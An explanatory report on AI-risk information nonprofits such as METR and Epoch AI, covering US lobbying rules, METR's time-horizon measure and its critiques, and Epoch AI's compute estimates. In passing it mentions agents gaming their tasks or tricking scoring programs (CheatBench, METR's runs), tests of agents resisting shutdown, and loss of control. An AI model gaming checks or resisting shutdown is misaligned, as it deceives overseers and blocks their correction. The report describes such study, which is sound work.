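# Nonprofits that inform the public about AI capabilities and risks, and their role in policy debate

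## What these organisations are and why they exist

A small number of nonprofit organisations, most in the United States, study what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do and how dangerous they might become, and publish their findings for people outside the AI companies. Some run tests, while others keep databases, build demonstrations, write scenarios of the future or organise open letters. They can be called "public-information nonprofits" because their main product is published information about AI capabilities or risks, whether or not they also campaign. The best known include METR, Epoch AI, CivAI, the AI Futures Project, the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Now Institute.

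### Judging AI from outside

The companies that build AI models know more about them than anyone else. Their staff can use a model for months before its release, read the records of its training and watch it fail in ways no customer will see. A legislator drafting a bill about the same model has the public version and whatever the company has chosen to publish. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), the research group's director, Jaime Sevilla, says that by default a few people close to the technology hold most of the information, while policymakers, journalists, other industries and outside researchers get a limited, delayed view.

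This report is mainly concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People increasingly use them as AI agents, which are models set up to carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent can take an instruction like "find the bug and fix it" and work alone for an hour. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a narrower test that scores and compares models on a fixed set of tasks, such as hard mathematics problems. Other evaluations, such as one that tests whether an agent would resist being shut down, may not produce a ranking of models.

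Much of the testing stems from a worry about loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and nobody can reliably stop or correct them any longer. Researchers use the term for outcomes ranging from costly but containable damage to human extinction. METR, which tests AI agents, thinks loss of control could happen unintentionally, either because decision-makers don't see the danger coming or because some of them see it but fail to coordinate on averting it. Published evidence helps more with the first problem than the second, since two companies that both see a danger may each still fear that the other will press on. For the second problem, METR hopes for ways to verify what developers are actually doing to reduce risk.

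### The organisations

METR (pronounced "meter", for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) aims to "inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems". Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 and still runs it. Its researchers test whether AI agents can do research, build software or carry out cyberattacks, and study whether a company would notice if its own agents misbehaved. The staff list has 27 technical and six operations people, besides the leadership and policy teams, which probably makes METR the largest of the groups that measure AI capabilities and risks.

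Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on hundreds of AI models. The success of their 2022 paper on the growth of computing power in AI training led them to turn the project into an organisation. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* lists its main products as databases, benchmarks, independent model tests and economic forecasts. It had 21 full-time staff by the end of 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026). The group describes itself as neutral on whether advancing AI will benefit society, and its former employees have gone on to work on both AI safety and automation. Co-founder Marius Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, while co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues left to start Mechanize, a company that makes data for automating people's work.

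Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, who had worked together at a real estate software company, founded CivAI in 2023. CivAI builds live software demonstrations instead of research papers, so that an official can, for example, watch a convincing deepfake being made. It has given more than 100 briefings to civil-society groups and government bodies.

The AI Futures Project, which has seven staff members, writes detailed scenarios. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, could not speculate freely in public while he worked at OpenAI, but he left in mid-2024 and started the project to write the long forecast he had promised years before, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts. The group's first major scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast. A later one, *AI 2040: Plan A*, illustrates what the group recommends to US policymakers.

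The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, conducts safety research, trains new researchers and argues publicly for particular laws or policies. The publications listed in its *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* include *CheatBench*, a September 2026 benchmark of how far agents game their tasks, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang.

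The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others set up the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to steer powerful technologies, including AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, away from extreme risks. It has more than 20 full-time staff, most of whom work in policy, outreach or grantmaking, according to its *About us* page. The public knows it mainly for its open letters. One, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

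The AI Now Institute comes from another tradition and objects to commercial surveillance, the concentration of power in very few companies and those companies' lack of public accountability. It started at New York University in 2017, has been independent since 2022, and lists about 20 people, including fellows and advisers. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) describes the industry for people already fighting corporate consolidation and economic injustice, and warns them that they will lose if they ignore AI.

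Government bodies do some of the same work, including Britain's AI Security Institute, the European Union's AI Office and a centre within NIST, the US standards agency. These bodies answer to ministers or officials, who can redirect them or keep their findings confidential; in early 2025 the British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is a mixed case. The nations at the 2023 Bletchley summit mandated it, but the more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over its content. The report summarises existing science, whereas METR and Epoch AI mostly produce new measurements.

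Commercial testers are harder to distinguish from the nonprofits by their work. Artificial Analysis, a company, publishes comparisons of AI models that closely resemble Epoch AI's, and Sevilla names it among the groups most similar to his own. Both also have paying clients. They differ in ownership, since a company can distribute its profits to its owners, while Epoch AI reinvests its profits in public data and reports.

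### From measuring to persuading, from catastrophe to present harm

Two scales help to sort these groups. The first runs from measuring to persuading. A group at the measuring end would publish its result whichever way it came out, while one at the persuading end uses information to pursue a particular law or a change in public attitudes. The second runs from worry about catastrophes that may lie ahead to worry about harms that people suffer now. The placements here are rough judgements.

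| Organisation | Measuring or persuading | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Measuring | Neither in particular; the pace and effects of AI |
| METR | Mostly measuring | Catastrophe, above all loss of control |
| CivAI | In between | Both: fraud and deepfakes, but also biological risks |
| AI Futures Project | In between, moving towards persuading | Catastrophe and concentrated power |
| Center for AI Safety | Both | Mostly catastrophe |
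| Future of Life Institute | Mostly persuading | Mostly catastrophe |
| AI Now Institute | Mostly persuading, from its own research | Present harms and corporate power |

The first scale separates these organisations less cleanly than it appears to. In its March 2025 comment on the US government's planned AI strategy, METR recommended that officials prepare for possible interventions, such as compulsory reporting of large training runs and outside oversight of companies' safety plans. Even Epoch AI, which makes no policy recommendations, comes fairly close to doing so. Sevilla's own example is an estimate of how many developers a proposed threshold would cover, with the remark that keeping the number small would mean raising the threshold. The choice of what to measure is also never quite neutral, since a group that spends its money on studying loss of control has already decided that the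 subject deserves attention.

People nearer the other end of the second scale dispute that decision. When the Future of Life Institute called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell objected that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and ignored harms already under way. The dispute has continued, and late in 2026 the AI Now Institute was featuring a press article headlined "The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot", with comments from its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf. The objection seems fair as a criticism of how attention is divided, but it is weaker as a criticism of the measurements themselves, and the line between present and future harms keeps moving. METR's page about itself used to list finding new cybersecurity flaws among the things AI would probably do some day, but METR has since removed the item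 because AI systems can now do it.

### What US law lets them do

An American nonprofit's tax status partly determines how far it may go in trying to persuade people. Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project, AI Now and the Center for AI Safety (2025) are all 501(c)(3) organisations, named after the paragraph of the US tax code that covers charities. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) from their taxable income. In return, the charity may not support or oppose any candidate for public office and may lobby only within limits.

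The general rule is that lobbying must not be a substantial part of what the charity does, which is vague. Most charities can choose a numerical limit instead. They may then spend on lobbying up to 20% of their first $500,000 of yearly spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next and 5% of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $5 million a year, as Epoch AI did in 2025, could put $400,000 into lobbying. (Epoch AI does not lobby, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*.)

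For groups that mainly provide information, the exclusions from the legal definition of lobbying matter more than the limit on how much they can do. Lobbying means, roughly, expressing a view on specific legislation to legislators or urging the public to contact them about it. Nonpartisan research does not count, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill, provided that it sets out the facts fully enough for readers to form their own opinion and does not directly urge them to act on the bill. Technical advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing does not count either, and comments to an executive agency about its rules usually don't. So a charity can publish test results, brief officials and testify by invitation without using much of its lobbying allowance.

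A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit for its purpose and may back candidates as long as that is not its primary activity, but its donors generally get no tax deduction. Groups that want both tax-deductible donations and unlimited lobbying often run two legal entities, and the 501(c)(4) often has "Action" in its name. For example, the Center for AI Safety has a sister organisation called the CAIS Action Fund, according to its job advertisement on Jobera.

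### From a one-sentence statement to regular testing

Organisations concerned about advanced AI existed long before the issue had a large public audience. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2000 and spent most of its first two decades on technical research. It turned to policy and public communication only in 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for some months and the audience was much larger.

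On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that Yann LeCun, who was then at Meta and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign either. The list has since grown to more than 700 names.

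The Center for AI Safety explained in its *Statement on AI Risk* that it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show people who took them seriously how many others did. The statement was a single sentence, which made it easier for people who disagreed about almost everything else to sign. But it included no estimate of how likely the danger was and no proposal for what to do. The signatures are evidence of what experts believe, but legislators cannot use them to judge how close any actual model has come to being dangerous.

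METR began as ARC Evals, a project within the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in 2023, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. For a while few people outside the field noticed. METR's press list has one entry for 2024, fourteen for 2025 and eight for 2026 up to early November. The list is weak evidence of a steady rise, because METR selects the entries and ten of those for 2025 fall within twelve days of July, around the release of a study of whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. Epoch AI's figures are firmer, though also self-reported. In 2025 its mentions in media and reports doubled to 107, and its active website users rose more than fourfold, to 987,000.

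In 2026, AI companies gave testers more access. Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, equipment and access to internal tools in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Demand for testing had already outgrown supply. In May, the mathematician Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quoted an account from inside METR that described staff struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, read all the safety claims developers were making, and run all the assessments companies and governments requested.

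## Turning test results into a number that outsiders can read

Most people who have heard of METR know it for its chart of AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 because benchmark scores mean little to people who don't know the benchmark. If a model's score on a set of coding problems rises from 60% to 75%, a legislator can tell that the model has improved, but not what new things it can do.

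Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains that a benchmark can compare models only when their scores fall between the extremes, since a really good model and an extremely good one both score 100%, while a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. Models now saturate benchmarks so quickly that no single set of scores covers much of the history of AI. Measuring tasks by how long they take people seemed to offer a way around this problem, because researchers can always add longer tasks and readers already understand hours.

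### From tasks to a curve

The method is to choose tasks, time skilled humans on them, run the models on the same tasks, fit a curve to the results, and find where the curve crosses 50%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks. Sixty-six are tasks that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as spotting which of four file names is a shell script. Most of the others take between one minute and 30 hours. For example, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Seven are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. A computer scores every task.

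To measure how long the tasks take people, METR recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and recorded more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' durations, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. The researchers estimated the human time for 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

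They then gave each model the tools to work as an agent, let it try each task about eight times, and scored each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR now keeps its results on a page called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which says that measuring one model takes at least a week or two. Part of that time goes to finding runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task.

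The curve comes from a standard statistical technique called logistic regression. It assumes that

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where P(success) is the probability that the model completes a given task, t is the task's human time, h is the model's time horizon, and β is a positive number that determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm log₂ counts doublings, so each doubling of t lowers the expression in the brackets by the same amount. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is exactly one half. When a task's human time equals the model's horizon, the difference between the logarithms is zero and the model has a 50% chance. The computer searches for the values of h and β that best match the model's passes and failures.

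Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than four hours, so the model's chance of success is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is σ(−1.2), or about 23%. Running the formula backwards gives the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is about 1.39, and 1.39 divided by 0.6 is about 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than four hours, or about 48 minutes.

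| Time the task takes a skilled human | Invented model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

Real models behave much like this one. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (reported by LessWrong contributor tdo, 2025, in *tdko's Shortform*). These figures imply a β of a little under 0.6.

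The formula doesn't explain why models fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats a horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark that depends on which humans set the times and which tasks were included.

### Common misreadings

In February 2026 MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", and The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) repeated the label in April. METR's staff agreed. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph", and the journalist Derek Thompson included her warning in his list of myths about the chart. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, had already published a long set of corrections in a January 2026 note for METR. He stood by the core results but thought many people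 overstated their precision and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support.

The hours in a model's time horizon measure how long a task takes a person, though people often think a model with a four-hour horizon can work unattended for four hours. An agent that can do a task at all is typically several times faster than a person, partly because it often writes in one go what a programmer would build up in stages. Running all night doesn't show that an agent has a long horizon, since it may be doing something a person would finish in a morning. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

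A four-hour horizon also doesn't mean the model can reliably do four-hour tasks, because by definition it fails at half of them. Kwa pointed out that some work isn't worth handing over until the success rate passes 98%. The curve of the invented model above passes that rate only for tasks shorter than three minutes, and even this figure relies on the formula further than METR does. Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, almost none of them faulty, which is more than METR's whole collection. The 80% figures are also less certain than they look, because h and β together determine the whole curve, so its upper part can't be fitted to the data separately.

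A model that fails half the time overall can still be consistent on individual tasks. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on the model completely for those.

A model's time horizon also depends on which people are timed. The people METR timed were new to each task, as a new hire or freelance contractor would be. Kwa and colleagues checked how much this matters by timing people on real problems in METR's own code. Contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' performance fitted the contractors' times. So a model with a four-hour horizon may not be able to do what an employee who knows the system can do in four hours, and in some cases its horizon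 could be equivalent to less than one hour of that employee's work.

Some readers went further and mistook the chart for a measure of how many jobs AI could replace or how close it was to taking over. Even on the tasks the chart covers, a longer horizon doesn't translate directly into less human work. Kwa noted that if an agent needs help half as often, each failure may be more complicated and take longer to resolve.

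### The measurements, and how the tasks ran out

The 2025 paper covered 12 frontier models released since 2019. GPT-2, the oldest, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, which METR added in a later version, had one of about 110 minutes. A straight line through the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of plausible values given the data) of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this slope more than any one model's figure. If the sample of tasks happens to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the rate of growth hardly changes. Extending the line, they expected a horizon of one month of working time, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

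By the end of 2025 the better models could do most of METR's tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, dropped 15 that had problems, and revised 53 others, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed humans on only five of these and used estimates for the rest.

When METR changed the tasks, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, as the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably differed slightly from the old ones in their spread of difficulty. The revised doubling time lay inside the old confidence interval, but this is less reassuring because most of the tasks were the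 same in both versions.

The confidence intervals on individual models show the collection approaching saturation:

| Model | Tasks | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Original | 2 h 2 min | 59 min to 4 h 12 min | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Version 1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4 |
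| Claude Opus 4.6 | Version 1.1 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 12 |

Intervals widen near the top of the range because no one can tell where a model's limit is until it fails at something. If it fails at only a handful of long tasks, leaving out two or three of them can double the estimate. METR calculates its intervals in roughly this way, by repeatedly resampling the tasks and refitting the curve. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

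The longer tasks in version 1.1 narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, but the gain lasted only about three weeks, until METR published a figure for Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she thought that forecast was much too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), although she didn't take the figure of 12 hours literally. The number of tasks solved may be more informative than the curve. According to her essay, of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

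In April, Lee (2026) warned that the chart might soon be obsolete in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It published no more points on that version of the chart. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents and the software business, follows METR's practice and leaves every model above 16 hours out of its trend line, including the models that most readers want to know about.

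The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, and METR said in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it must do so, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost around a hundred thousand dollars to make, and argues that each new generation of benchmarks costs more than the last. The cost of timing people on tasks also rises in direct proportion to the length of the tasks. Four attempts at each of 30 week-long tasks would take 4,800 hours, nearly twice the total METR recorded for the 2025 paper.

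### The November 2026 update

METR released a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that measurement was also becoming more difficult. They added tasks that would take humans far longer than any in the earlier collections, and open-ended tasks with no answer a computer can check.

On tasks with checkable answers, frontier models' horizons have kept growing. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's account that they have been doubling about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person around a working week. This pace falls between the two that METR gave in January, one for models since 2023 and one for models since 2024. If it held, horizons would reach one month around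 the middle of 2027, a year before the earliest date in the original paper. However, the human times behind the one-week figure are mostly estimates, so it is less precise than the early horizons of a few minutes.

Even the chart's history is easy to get wrong. Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised a second article in MIT Technology Review, both reported that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four months is roughly the rate since 2023 in the January revision.

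The models did worse on work that required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored as they might a colleague's proposal. The researchers considered none of them useful. In another test, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than humans did. The models are improving, and METR called Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But METR has too few judgment tasks to draw a trend with any confidence. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

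The way companies train their models is a likely reason for the gap. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check millions of attempts. A computer can check whether code runs or a proof holds, but it can't easily check whether a research idea was worth a year of someone's time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a recent speed-up in several measures of progress and found it mainly in those for programming and mathematics.

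The judgment tasks matter because they resemble the part of AI research that companies would have to automate before AI could improve itself without people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of claims about rapid AI progress, welcomed METR's move towards open-ended tests, said he wasn't surprised by the results, and thought much more work was needed.

### Are the tasks too artificial?

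Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, is the most sweeping attack on the method. It calls the tasks contrived and unrealistic, but credits METR with being open about this. METR's tasks have clear instructions and are scored by a program, whereas real work is often vague, depends on what colleagues said last month, and ends when somebody is satisfied. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) thought that such a clear trend across such different tasks probably reflected something real, but noted that automatic scoring restricts the tasks to the kind on which reinforcement learning works best.

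METR has replied that messiness lowers models' performance more than it changes the trend. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation keeps changing while the agent works. Models did worse on the messier half of the tasks but improved at a similar rate on both halves. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, where the horizon doubled even faster, about every 70 days. This is decent evidence, but it comes from tasks that a computer could score. METR has since found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

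Newer figures from inside the AI companies make the gap look large. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did less well on real tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, he found horizons on real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated estimates were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

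Naam's ratios overstate the case against METR's measurements because the longer figures were other people's extrapolations. They were based on models' scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities and went well beyond the range in which METR trusted its own results. Still, better data probably won't close the whole gap. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations would predict. If that continued, it would count against METR's claim that only the level differs, but five months of data from one company are too little to tell.

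In Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two that score highest on Epoch AI's index, tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee. The complaint about artificial tasks therefore seems right about the models' level of ability, and AI agents can probably do much less in a real office now than the chart suggests.

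### The human testers

Witkin also complained that METR had based its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". The sample is thin. People made 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the 2025 paper, but only 286 succeeded, and METR discarded the failures when it estimated how long each task takes. Kwa acknowledged that counting the failures would have made the tasks look longer, that top engineers would be faster than the people METR recruited, and that using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would have raised the times by about 25%.

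Most of these choices affect the level but not the trend. If every human time were twice as long, every model's horizon would double and the slope of the line would stay the same. Kwa also relied on the wide range of task lengths. A task of many hours takes roughly 10,000 times as long as one of a few seconds, so a moderate error in timing makes little difference.

This defence is good for the trend since 2019 but weaker for the recent one. If METR's estimates are wrong mainly for long tasks, the error mostly affects the newest models and changes the slope at the end of the trend line. Kwa credited this point to his colleague Tom Cunningham, who had noticed that most of the longer tasks had no human timings and that METR might therefore be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. If the long tasks really take people half as long as METR thinks, the newest models' horizons would also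 be about half as long, and about four months of apparent progress would disappear. The November update is more exposed to this problem than the original paper was because most of its times are estimates.

### Differences between kinds of work

The single figure given as a model's time horizon covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, largely because models misread the screen. Epoch AI's essay *Where's my ten minute AGI* gives an example from OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. Humans typically needed less than two minutes and got about 73% right, while the best AI systems of the time got little more than 40%. Yet the same systems could search in moments through texts that would take a person days to read. Horizons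 are shorter still for physical tasks, and Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

METR answers that horizons grow exponentially in the other areas too, from different starting points. That holds only where longer tasks are harder for AI. The researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji told MIT Technology Review that one shouldn't assume they are, and some cases support her. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, and a model's chance of completing it. Kwa said he still didn't know why. METR also found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. The method can still produce a number for work like this, but that number means very little.

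### A statistical re-analysis

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve and let the data determine its shape.

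The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks that take a person half an hour were on average only slightly harder for AI than two-minute tasks. A rise in a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although the two look the same on METR's chart. The revised curve was also better than the standard method at predicting results on tasks that hadn't been used to fit it. It changed the estimates most for models of the GPT-4 era, moving some of their horizons outside METR's original confidence intervals. It made almost no difference for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian didn't dispute the exponential growth.

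METR had anticipated some of this. In his January note, Kwa recommended a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to support one. He explained that METR kept a simpler one because it had too few tasks, wanted a method that people could easily understand, and already had to run about 300,000 fits to reproduce its results. The re-analysis suggests that the simplification did limited harm. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and when they rescaled the estimates to fit METR's scale, the results matched its published horizons almost perfectly. So the chart may be a better guide to how models compare with one another than to how many minutes of human work each can do.

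Gregory Lewis makes a stronger objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026). He argues that benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not by how much, because a small rise in score might reflect a huge gain in ability or hardly any. If so, nobody can use them to say how fast AI is progressing. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans weakens the objection, since an hour is a real unit and four hours are four times as long as one. But the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is an example of the problem Lewis describes, and it occurs in the middle of the best-known attempt to avoid that problem.

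Their data stopped at tasks of about 30 hours. They saw no reason to expect the relation between human time and difficulty to stay roughly linear beyond that, and they recommended checking its shape whenever a benchmark adds longer tasks. Kwa noted that work lasting months also tends to involve other people, while one person could do any of the tasks in METR's collection at the time alone. He thought it unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need the guidance a manager gives an employee, and METR had no tasks that could test this.

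## Databases, indexes and company grades built from public information

Researchers can learn a good deal about AI from papers, building permits and the test scores that companies publish, without the model access and paid participants that METR needs to measure a time horizon. Epoch AI keeps what it calls the most comprehensive public databases of this kind. The main one covers more than 3,200 machine learning systems, the earliest from 1950, and records each one's size, training data, hardware and cost where its staff can find them. Other databases cover chip sales, more than 500 large clusters of AI chips, and data centres, which Epoch AI monitors through satellite images and permit records. Anyone may download and reuse the data for free.

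Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is among the most heavily used entries. It allows comparisons across companies and decades, and lawmakers have used it to define which models some laws cover. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The leading companies usually keep the figure secret, so there may have been larger runs.

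### Estimating training compute

If a paper gives the figure, Epoch AI's staff simply enter it. If it doesn't, they have two main methods, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out. The one they prefer is to count the operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from, counted again each time the model sees them. The six is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Passing a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. For models that use only part of their network for each token, Epoch AI counts only the parameters in use.

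The 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its large model had 213 million parameters and trained on 25,000 tokens at each of 300,000 steps, or 7.5 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion, or about 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Epoch AI's more careful, layer-by-layer count is 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in word lookup tables, which involve almost no arithmetic. Without them, the rule gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸.

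The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that a training run achieves, typically 30% to 50%, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. OpenAI disclosed that its 2020 image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second at the numerical precision Epoch AI assumes OpenAI used. At 30% utilisation, with 86,400 seconds in a day, training took an estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. For another model, MedBERT, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of four because the precision and chip settings are unknown.

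When a company discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that would normally produce the model's score. This works only if the company trains its models about as efficiently as the others do. If it trains them more efficiently, they will score higher for the same compute and the estimate will be too high. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by using models of similar efficiency for comparison. To estimate compute for leading models of 2024, for example, it used only models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, or more so. It also warns users to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

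Each entry carries one of three labels. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three of the estimate, "likely" means a factor of ten, and "speculative" means a factor of 31. GPT-4's entry is speculative because it depends on second-hand reports about how long the training took. For a speculative estimate of 10²⁶, the 90% range runs from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷, nearly a thousandfold. Charts that show such an estimate as a dot next to well-documented ones can easily make them look equally precise.

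### Anthropic's correction

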